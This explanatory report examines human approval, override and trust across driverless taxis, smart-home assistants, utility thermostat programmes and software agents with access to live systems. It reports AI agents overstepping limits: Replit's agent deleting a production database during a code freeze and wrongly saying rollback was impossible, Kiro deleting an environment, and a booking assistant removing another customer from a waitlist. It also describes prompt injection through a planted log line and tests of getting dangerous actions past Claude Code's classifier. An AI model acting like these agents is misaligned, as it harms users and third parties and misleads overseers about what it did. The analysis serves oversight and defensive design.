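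Ridership does not measure how much people outside the taxis trust them. Passengers can choose another company, but cyclists and ambulance drivers have to share the road with the taxis. At the San Francisco hearing, most public speakers opposed Waymo, and the president of the firefighters' union asked for assurance that the taxis would not block roads in an emergency. The speakers were not a representative sample. Unions and drivers for Uber and Lyft had held a rally beforehand, and some of them stand to lose work to driverless taxis. The firefighters' complaint is harder to discount because city officials reported the same obstruction.

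A fair comparison would ask the same questions of riders, people who live on the taxis' routes and emergency workers, and record how often each person had encountered a stalled taxi. Riders might well be the most trusting, partly because people who distrust the taxis don't ride in them.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect machines to be far safer than humans and accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about those limitations, including the role of remote staff. Waymo has explained how its staff help when a taxi encounters confusing cones. The fire department would probably learn more from knowing how many taxis each employee can serve in an emergency, but Waymo keeps its staffing ratios confidential.

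## Thermostats, locks and assistants in the home

A home assistant that needs approval has to ask whoever is home, who may be busy, tired or a child, whereas a driverless taxi can ask a trained employee. The companies that make home assistants therefore let most commands run immediately and ask for confirmation only for a few, such as unlocking a door. Electricity companies that adjust customers' thermostats usually ask for permission only once, when the customer enrols.

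### No question, a yes or a PIN

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies whose devices work with the Google Assistant, describes three grades of command.

| Grade | What the user must do | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | Nothing more | Turning on the lights |
| Acknowledgement | Answer yes or no | Switching an air conditioner to heating |
| PIN | Give a code | Unlocking a door |

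If a woman asks for the lights, the Assistant sends the command to the light maker's server, which turns them on and reports their new state. If she asks the Assistant to unlock the front door, the request takes longer:

1. The Assistant sends the command to the lock maker's server.
2. The server refuses and replies that it needs a PIN.
3. The Assistant asks for the code, and she says it.
4. The Assistant sends the command again with the digits.
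5. The server checks the digits. If they are right, it unlocks the door. If they are wrong, the Assistant asks again, and after too many failures the server can send her to the lock's app.

The lock maker's server checks the code, so the door stays locked even if the Assistant mishears a remark about the weather as a request to unlock it. IMDA prefers hard limits of this kind to written instructions.

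Device makers can choose how much confirmation most commands need, but Google requires a PIN for some before it will certify a product. These include unlocking a door, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, opening a garage or window, and restarting a router. Locking a door needs at most a yes. The lighter check seems right, because a person locked out by mistake can ring the bell, whereas a door unlocked by mistake may go unnoticed all night.

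The maker can also take the circumstances into account. For example, a door might require a challenge only when the user's electronic key fob isn't nearby.

Only one of Google's two examples of acknowledgement gives the user something to check. When she asks for heating, the Assistant asks whether she is sure she wants the air conditioner to heat to 28 degrees, a temperature she hadn't mentioned. In the other example, the Assistant says it is dimming the living room light and asks if she is sure. She learns nothing new, and after a week of such questions she would probably say yes without listening.

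The compulsory PINs mostly protect against burglary and spying. PINs are not required for ovens and heaters, although an oven that comes on by mistake could do far more damage than an open window. Makers can add their own checks, and Google's *Enhance and secure your Cloud-to-cloud integrations* explains how to require a spoken acknowledgement before a washing machine starts. Google requires acknowledgement only for changing the temperature setting of air conditioners in Japan.

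### What Alexa may do when nobody has asked

Amazon's assistant, Alexa, has voice unlocking turned off until the user enables it in the app. According to Consumer Reports, users must re-enter their account password and set a PIN, which they then have to say each time they unlock the door. Schlage (2023), a lock maker, explains that the PIN has four digits and that three wrong attempts disable voice unlocking until the user turns it on again in the app.

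If the PIN is random, a stranger with three guesses has a 0.03% chance of opening the door, but a guest who has overheard the PIN can open it on the first try. Schlage recommends changing the PIN regularly, which helps only until another guest overhears the new one. SimpliSafe's *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate* describes a stricter rule, under which the company's lock ignores spoken requests to unlock and customers have to use the app, a keypad or their hands.

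Schlage also says that users can include unlocking in Alexa *routines*, sets of actions prepared in advance. Such a routine resembles the lasting approvals that some programming tools offer, because the user consents before she knows the circumstances. A routine that unlocks the door for a cleaner at nine is convenient, but it will also unlock the door when the cleaner is ill and doesn't come.

Amazon has separate rules for *Hunches*, which are Alexa's guesses about what a user has forgotten. At first Alexa only mentioned them, such as by saying at bedtime that the kitchen lights were still on. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020) announced that customers could soon let it act by itself on lights, thermostats, water heaters and robot vacuums. The suggestions are on by default (*Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*), but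 the automatic actions start only after the user sets them up (*Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches*).

When Amazon first let Alexa act on hunches without asking, the feature did not cover locks. Amazon initially told a reporter that it did, then corrected itself, according to Gizmodo's *Alexa Can Now Proactively Act on Hunches on Its Own* (2021). Alexa could therefore unlock a door for a user who asked and gave the PIN, but not on a hunch.

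This is a good principle for lamps, because a wrong guess does almost no harm. It works less well for smart plugs, which Alexa may also turn on or off based on a hunch. One plug may power a lamp and another a freezer, and the software has little way to distinguish them unless the user has named them clearly.

Amazon's choice of defaults probably matters more than the settings menu. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, covers 1,263 California homes with ecobee thermostats over nine years. In 63.4% of them, residents kept the factory schedules and hardly varied the temperature, apparently because they had set up the thermostat once and never changed the settings again. If people treat permissions the same way, most homes will keep whatever Amazon switched on.

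### When the utility adjusts the thermostat

On a hot afternoon, air conditioners can push electricity demand close to the limit of what the grid can supply. In a *demand response* programme, customers let the utility adjust their thermostats at such times, usually for payment. During an *event*, which typically lasts a few hours, the utility raises the target temperature by a few degrees so that the air conditioner runs less. The utility may also cool the house beforehand (*precooling*). The customer consents once to all events rather than approving each one, but she is on the loop for each event because she can usually override it by changing the temperature back.

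Ontario's Peak Perks programme pays $75 for enrolling and $20 for staying on into the next year. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each of nine three-hour events in 2024 had about 139,000 participants, who cut demand by an average of 0.59 kW each and 82 MW in total.

Much of that demand comes back later. Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026) studied a similar programme run by Hydro One, another Ontario utility. Enrolled homes used 35% less electricity than others in the first hour of an event and 20% less in the third, then roughly 13% to 17% more for about seven hours afterwards. Moving the demand was still useful because the grid was short of power at four o'clock and had plenty at nine.

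Payment seems to persuade people to enrol, though not many. In the same trial, about 7 in 10,000 households joined after a postcard about the money, compared with 3 in 10,000 after one about the environment. Many of the households that didn't join had no central air conditioning or smart thermostat, so low enrolment doesn't show that they distrusted the utility.

### How often residents override

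*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) examined data from 6,389 thermostats in North America. In the summer of 2019, residents overrode the temperature settings during these events 12.9% of the time, and the programmes lost a similar share of the expected cut in demand. Overrides depended most on how often residents normally changed the temperature, how hot it was outside, how long the event lasted, and residents' experience of earlier events.

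Other estimates are much higher. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) found that users overrode 35% of the utilities' control in data donated by ecobee owners. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier work in which overrides eliminated nearly half of the possible reduction. These studies cover different programmes and may count overrides differently. If a user overrides the control five minutes before an event ends, one study might count the whole event as lost, while another might count only the five minutes.

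The range is uncomfortably wide for a utility. Suppose 100,000 air conditioners would each use 0.7 kW less if nobody intervened, a total reduction of 70 MW. If the loss matches the 12.9% rate, the utility gets 61 MW. If it loses half, it gets 35 MW and quickly needs another source of power. Using data from 403 thermostats in a California programme, Craig and Vaishnav argue in *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* that earlier research probably overstated how much such programmes help keep the grid reliable, because it left out real override behaviour.

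An average rate also doesn't show which households override. If every household independently had a 12.9% chance of overriding in each event, 71% would override at least once in nine events. At the other extreme, the same 13% of households might override every time and the rest never. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covered about 5,000 US households, found that past overrides were an important predictor of later ones, so the truth seems closer to the second case.

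Discomfort explains much of when people override their thermostats. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* used data from 27,764 thermostats, both in ordinary use and during events. On average, people who changed the temperature by 2 °F did so after about 30 minutes, and those who changed it by 8 °F did so after 15. An override is poor evidence of distrust, because someone hot enough to change the setting may still think the programme is a fair deal.

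Bourg, Godinez and colleagues point out in *Beyond Automation* that utilities routinely remove customers who override often, which can make the utilities' own figures look better than they should. The remaining customers are those who put up with the events, so their low override rate is weak evidence about the customers who were removed.

Bourg and colleagues also ran 54 events in 63 California homes between 2023 and 2025. Three of them work for Olivine, the company that controlled the thermostats. Residents could always override, and when they did, they tended to set the temperature about a degree beyond its pre-event level. An override can therefore add to demand at the worst moment. Precooling, which utilities use partly to keep people comfortable, was associated with slightly more overrides. Some residents said in interviews that the swing from cool to warm made them notice the heat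 more.

In the spring of 2025, the researchers sent thermostats a new setting every hour to follow the price of electricity. Residents received up to seven notifications per event, and no thermostat completed every adjustment on any test day. Bourg and colleagues blame notification fatigue. Fatigue may have contributed, but this brand of thermostat rejected a signal only when it was not in cooling mode, and many people may not have had the air conditioning on in May. A thermostat is also less likely to complete seven adjustments than one. A fair test would send the hourly changes with and without notifications in the same week of July.

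### When customers could not override

A utility that loses a third of its reduction to overrides may be tempted to block them. One of the two thermostat brands in the California test lets the operator block overrides, but the researchers left that feature off.

In August 2022, customers of Xcel Energy in Colorado found that for some hours they could not override their thermostats. Residents were normally on the loop, meaning they could watch the system and step in, but during those hours they could only watch. The case shows that a resident's override can depend on software that someone else controls, and that it can be unavailable on the days when the resident most wants it.

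The lockout is much weaker evidence about trust. Heat alone makes people angry, and reporters hear mainly from those who complain. Testing whether the lockout damaged trust would require comparing how many customers left the programme in the following months with how many leave in a normal year. A departure rate of 6% would look alarming if the usual rate were 2%, but not if it were already 6%. Customers of a neighbouring utility who had a working override on the same hot afternoon would make a better comparison. Experiments that randomly assign whether people can intervene can answer the question more directly.

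Letting a utility block overrides may be justified in a real emergency, when the alternative could be a blackout that turns off every air conditioner in the district. But a customer who enrolled for a small payment might reasonably assume she could always change her mind. A clause deep in the terms may be legally sufficient, but she won't find out about it until she tries to cool an 82 °F house in the afternoon. A utility that wants this power should say so plainly when she enrols, state the highest temperature it may set and for how long, and let anyone whom heat could make seriously ill override it.

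### Assistants built on language models

Earlier assistants matched what a user said to a set of preset requests, such as "lock my front door". In 2025 and 2026, assistants built on large language models also gained control of home devices, and these can work out what to do from a vaguer remark. If a user says he is going to bed, the assistant might turn off the lights, lower the heating and lock the door, although he mentioned none of these.

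Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons*, part of the documentation for its language-model assistant, Alexa+, covers locks, cameras and alarm systems. The old rules for the riskiest commands remain. Under Amazon's guidance for lock makers, last changed on 30 September 2026, unlocking is still off until the user enables it, and Google still requires a PIN for it.

Outside text, such as an email that an assistant reads, can mislead it into giving commands that no resident wanted. A PIN is a good safeguard against this as long as the assistant doesn't know it. The lock maker's server checks the PIN, so a misled assistant would have to ask a person for it, and that person would probably wonder why. This protection would be lost if the assistant had kept the PIN from an earlier conversation.

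A spoken yes is a weaker form of confirmation. In Google's system, the Assistant reports the user's answer to the device maker as a simple "true". The maker can't tell whether anybody spoke, so it has to trust the software that collected the answer. For anything dangerous, it would be safer for ordinary code outside the language model to ask the question and record the answer.

Neither check helps when the command looks harmless. Suppose a family leaves for two weeks and asks the assistant to turn everything off. Switching off a plug needs no PIN, so the assistant also turns off the freezer, and the food thaws. Asking about every plug would be annoying. Asking once about the whole plan would be better, provided the question listed everything about to be switched off, so that someone could notice the freezer.

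### One person's rules, everyone's home

All these arrangements rely on a user's consent, but a home often has several people in it. Peak Perks enrols the electricity customer, but the person at home with a baby on a hot afternoon may be someone else, who never agreed to enrol and may not receive any of the payment.

A resident who did not enroll the thermostat may not know that a demand-response event is under way. In the California interviews, users of one brand had seen notifications only in the app, and users of the other had seen none. A resident without the app would notice only that the house was getting warmer. If she turns the thermostat down, the data record this as an override by the household, so some of the overrides in these studies may be disagreements between the person who enrolled and another resident who was too hot.

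A PIN shows that the speaker knows the code, but not who she is or whether she lives in the home. Whoever sets it decides who else can unlock the door or turn off the camera by voice. This helps keep burglars out, but it also gives one resident power over another, and an abusive person could use it to watch their partner or shut them out. Stronger confirmation makes this worse because it leaves the person without the code fewer ways around it.

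A notice on the thermostat would reach people who don't have the app. A physical control that the account holder cannot disable would help them more. Any adult should be able to leave the house, cover a camera in her own bedroom and cool a dangerously hot room without asking the person who bought the equipment. Some conflicts remain, because a four-year-old may also be able to open a latch that any adult can open from the inside. The household has to settle those conflicts itself, and it helps if everyone who lives there knows the rules and who can change them.

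## Software agents with access to live computer systems

A home assistant works with a short list of devices, but a software agent can often run commands on a computer as a programmer would. *Coding agents* write and test programs. *Operations agents* keep programs running, for example by restarting one that has crashed. Both may have access to live systems, where one short command can erase a database that thousands of customers rely on.

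### Forbid, allow or ask

Permission software checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a design with three steps and give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example:

1. If a rule forbids the action, the software blocks it.
2. If no rule forbids the action and another rule allows it, it goes ahead without a question.
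3. If no rule covers the action, a person decides.

The software has to check forbidden commands before allowed ones because a command can match both rules. Suppose a team allows every command that begins with "git", a tool that stores all versions of a program's code, but forbids the git command that overwrites the shared history. If the software checked the allowed commands first, the overwrite would go through. The third step briefly delays commands nobody thought of, which could otherwise destroy a database.

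The weak point is the rules that users add to avoid permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written at least one such rule. Many had allowed any program in a language such as Python. That allows almost everything, because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start any other command, though the users may have had only a harmless test script in mind. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

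### Reading, proposing, changing and deleting

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes rules based on both the kind of action and the system it affects. Many companies keep three copies of a program: a development copy where programmers try things out, a test copy, and a production copy that customers use. The table applies the proposed rules to the checkout program of an online shop.

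| Kind of action | Example | Development | Test | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at the error log | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Draft a change to the settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person must accept the draft before it takes effect |
| Change | Restart the program | Automatic | Automatic, and staff get a notice | Needs approval |
| Delete | Remove the program | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

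If the checkout starts to fail, the agent can read the logs of all three copies. It can also restart the development copy any number of times, because only programmers will notice. A restart in production could interrupt customers who are paying, so an engineer has to approve it. Even with approval, the agent can't delete the production program and can only draft the deletion for a person to carry out. Dayos sorted its IT tickets by similar questions about severity and reversibility, but the table's rules for the same action can also differ from place to place.

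Even the top row needs some care, because production logs can contain customers' personal data and text written by outsiders. Podala Narasimha describes an attacker who gets a line into a log telling any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout. Automatic reading is safe only if other controls limit what the agent can do after reading hostile text.

The kind of action is also not enough on its own to decide whether an agent needs human review. *Scaling* a program means changing how many copies of it run at once. The same command can make a routine change from four copies to six or shut the program down by setting the number to zero. The framework's sample rules therefore check the number and forbid zero outright.

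Enforcing such a table is harder than writing it. Podala Narasimha's sample code, labeled illustrative in the paper, requires approval for restarts in production but has no rule for restarts elsewhere, so it would block the development restart that the table permits. This mistake is safe, but another could allow an action that the table restricts. A company can check its rules by having an agent attempt one action for each of the table's twelve cells.

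### Approving one exact action

When an action needs approval, a *gateway* (a program between the agent and its tools) holds the request. In Podala Narasimha's example, an alert reports errors in the checkout, one agent summarises the logs, and another proposes a restart. The gateway shows the on-call engineer the requester's identity, the reason, the exact command and a preview of its effect. Her approval applies only to that command, and it expires.

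To tie the approval to the command, the gateway computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the command changes. Suppose she approves a restart of the checkout at 2 pm. If the agent then tries to restart the payment system, the hash doesn't match and the gateway blocks the command. But if the agent repeats the checkout restart at 8 pm, just after a big sale has begun, the hash still matches even though the circumstances have changed, so the approval also needs to expire.

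The hash covers the text of a command but not everything the command depends on. If the engineer approves "run cleanup.py" and the agent then edits that file, the command will look the same but do something else. The gateway would need to include the file's contents in the hash.

Exact approvals also mean more requests, so they suit production changes better than the hundreds of small steps in ordinary programming.

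### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what people do with these permissions, using two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first contains 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions, such as editing a file) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The second comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

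Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* (periods of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it.

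This is plausible, because a new user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the agent asks, while someone who has switched the questions off has to interrupt the agent. But the experienced users in the data had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the study. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

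The interruptions are also weak evidence that people would stop a dangerous action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. Watching an agent also gets harder the longer it works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and they could miss a harmful action such as deleting a database, which can take only a second.

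Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These questions are a useful extra check, but they depend on the agent recognising that it needs help, as a driverless taxi must.

Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls. Claude labelled 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found signs of at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, for 80% of the calls, and signs of human involvement for 73%. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's own checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

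Even with an irreversible share of 0.8%, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. The "irreversible" label is also uncertain, because it depends on facts that may not appear in the tool call. For example, deleting a file is easy to reverse if someone backed it up the night before, but the classifier may have no way to detect the backup.

Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its data, experienced users stop approving every action when they have the choice. But the study did not measure how much harm occurred when users approved each action or when they only watched the agent, so it does not establish that watching is as safe. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run for longer.

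### A classifier in place of the approver

Claude Code has an *auto mode*, in which a second AI model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been accepting 93% of approval requests. In a later count by Anthropic, the figure was 97%.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, since programmers can review and undo such edits. The mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. Most other actions, including shell commands and connections to outside services, go to the classifier, which has more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs, and releasing software to production. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in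 a session, a person takes over the approvals. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software shuts it down.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. This is a good precaution because a persuasive excuse from the agent or a hostile instruction on a web page can't influence the classifier directly.

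The check has a quick stage that flags anything doubtful and a slower stage that rechecks only those items. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
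| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 real cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, one user's request to "clean up" a proposed change did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the shared history. An approval tied to one exact command avoids this mistake.

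Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how many dangerous actions people would miss. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to measure this. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

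Human review added very little to the classifier in this test. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused only six, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Under the expected-cost rule, with the same illustrative figures as before, each $5 review by these testers would have saved about $1.36.

However, the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people read some requests closely. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but they must at least have read it. A company could therefore ask people to approve a plan at the start and then separately approve the few commands in it that could do lasting harm.

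Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the one with paid testers because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

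Anthropic measured its own product while preparing to make auto mode the default, which it began doing for several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. Outside firms ran some further tests at Anthropic's request. One of them, Apollo Research, designed attacks to get dangerous actions past the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. An independent repeat of the experiment with programmers working on their own projects would be more convincing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

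### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was using it in a 12-day experiment. According to SFist (2025), he posted on 18 July that the agent had deleted his entire database during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

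The first failure was that an agent meant to work on the development copy had permission to delete live data, which would not be allowed under the table above. In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. With that separation, the same command would have damaged only a copy.

There was also no working approval gate, because the freeze was an instruction to the agent and no software enforced it. Tom's Hardware reports that Masad promised to enforce future freezes. Replit also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risk to live code.

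The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back, but he then recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). Masad, quoted by The Stack, wrote that Replit had backups and a one-click way to restore a project. Users need to be able to find that feature without asking the agent, because a language model can give a confident answer about backups without checking whether any exist. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking" is equally poor evidence of what went wrong.

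### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Accounts of the second case conflict. In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

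Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* attributes the failure to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). The company says the failure affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

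These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved when it calls their involvement a coincidence. If both are right, the engineer's access rights made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to carry it out. On either account, the permission controls failed to prevent the deletion.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But companies can often give experienced engineers broad permissions without harm, because an engineer would rarely fix a small fault by deleting everything, and they can't assume the same of an agent. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To show that they are equally rare, it would need to compare failures per thousand changes with and without AI, and it hasn't published those figures.

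An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. Either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed the default, and the public accounts don't settle which. If an engineer approved it, it would matter whether the request made it clear that Kiro was about to delete the environment.

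Recovery succeeded, but it was slow if it took 13 hours. Cost Explorer only helps customers track spending, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The same delay would have been far more serious for a service that runs customers' websites.

### Who decides what needs approval

Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom address such failures in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Their guidance is voluntary, like the 2025 guidance for physical plants, which several of the same agencies helped to write.

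The agencies advise that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The guidance recommends approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, and gives three examples: resetting a system, sending data out of the network, and deleting critical records. Operators should classify other actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility.

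The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both, and the evidence in the logs is lost. A rule limiting the agent to its job would have caught the second request, which its access rights allowed.

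Permissions can also become outdated. If software checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker may be able to use a permission long after it should have expired. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions at each request and using temporary credentials for high-impact actions. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions.

For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They can then extend an agent's access and independence in stages, and withdraw them after failures. Approval rules for dangerous actions are still needed to stop an agent with a low-risk task from doing something dangerous along the way, such as deleting a database while fixing a small fault.

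Many companies already let agents do more than this advice recommends. The riskier uses that Anthropic found on its systems included retrieving patients' medical records and releasing bug fixes to live websites, although some of this activity may have been tests.

Auto mode only partly fits the guidance. People write the classifier's rules, and the agencies suggest a second agent to check new tasks against policy. But a model still decides how the rules apply to each command, and it missed 17% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. For the three high-stakes actions the agencies name, a fixed rule always requiring a person's approval would be closer to their recommendation.

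### Another customer's place in the queue

On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about a gym's booking system. An AI assistant had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed by changing bookings without approval. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse.

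The Directorate treats this as *specification gaming*, in which a system achieves the stated goal in a way the person who set it did not intend. It advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to approve what they do, especially when their actions affect other people. But booking a gym class looks low-risk, and the user could not easily have predicted that it would involve someone else's place in a queue.

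The user's approval would not have made the action fair either, because someone else lost their place. The gym was better placed to prevent the harm. Its booking system should have refused any request from one customer to remove another, whether an agent or a person made it. The Directorate therefore advises online services to check their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly. Gym staff could perhaps have restored the customer's place, but only if someone noticed before the class began.

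### Enforcement outside the model

Developers reported in 2026 that agents had gone beyond what their users had authorised, so something outside the model needs to enforce approval rules. The gym's server could have enforced them in that case, and a company can enforce them in its own systems.

Podala Narasimha starts by assuming that an attacker already controls everything the agent does. In the example of the hostile log line, a separate agent reads the log and passes on a summary, so the agent that controls the checkout is less likely to follow the attacker's instruction. If that agent tries to shut down the checkout anyway, the gateway blocks the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, the software that controls the servers blocks the request under its own rule. That rule still applies if the agent uses a stolen password to bypass the gateway.

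Like Google's two checks on cooling commands, the layers protect against a single faulty rule but not against a shared mistake, such as leaving a new production system off both lists. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the layers would stop a real attack or how much they would slow ordinary work.

Fixed rules also can't ensure that a permitted action is wise. Suppose the checkout keeps failing because of a fault in a separate database, and the agent keeps restarting the checkout. Every restart follows the rules, but each one makes matters worse by interrupting customers. If an engineer has to approve each restart, she may realise after the second that the fault lies elsewhere, or she may just keep approving them. Podala Narasimha proposes limiting how many times an agent can try to repair the same program before it must stop and hand the problem to a person.

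## Research on approval, override and trust

An engineer who approves a third restart of a failing program without reading the request may trust the agent or may just be busy, and the log records the same click either way. Psychologists studied such decisions long before software agents existed, mostly with pilots, plant operators and volunteers who made forecasts on a computer. Much of the automation in the older studies involved no machine learning, but its users also had to decide whether to leave it alone or step in.

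### Four things that people call trust

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and asked how much of it applies to machines. They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person trusts a system when she expects it to help her reach her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trust makes reliance more likely, but she may still not use a system she trusts because she is confident in her own skill, has no time to switch it on, or thinks the benefit is too small to justify the effort of setting it up.

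Two more terms are *acceptance*, a person's willingness to have a system installed and to keep it, and *warranted trust*, trust that the system's actual performance justifies. Warranted trust is close to what Lee and See call appropriate trust. Each of the four needs to be measured separately, as the office building with AI heating shows.

| Concept | How to measure it in the office building |
|---|---|
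| Reported trust | Ask the caretaker to rate the heating software from 1 to 7 |
| Reliance | Record the share of hours in which she leaves it in control |
| Acceptance | Ask whether she would renew the contract, or see whether she does |
| Warranted trust | Compare her estimate of how often its settings are right with the record |

Companies often measure one of approval, override and trust but report another. For example, people stop using automatic insulin dosing because of its alarms and override thermostats because they feel hot, so low use is a poor measure of distrust.

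### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See describe two opposite failures in how people use automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation when one shouldn't. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. *Disuse* is rejecting automation that would work, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust might have helped the paper mills, but it would have made the ship's crew even less likely to check their position.

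They therefore advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. It has good *resolution* when a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. It has high *specificity* when it follows the capability of a particular function, or changes as conditions change.

Trust that is well calibrated on average isn't enough for a reviewer to choose which decisions to check. Suppose a building's heating software chooses one setting a day, and over 700 days it gets 6 of 600 mild days wrong and 30 of 100 frosty ones. The caretaker correctly believes it is right about 95% of the time. If she has time to check 100 days and picks them at random, she will find about five of the 36 bad settings. If she knows the software is weak in frost and checks only the frosty days, she will find 30, with the same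 overall trust and the same amount of work.

Trust can also rise without any improvement in the system. Lee and See describe studies in which more realistic images made people rely more on automated cues, and detailed pictures made pilots more likely to follow advice blindly. A company could probably raise its trust scores by redesigning a screen. Showing operators how the system has performed in different situations, as Lee and See recommend, would do more good. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm may sometimes be better because people can tell when to rely on it.

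### How trust falls and recovers

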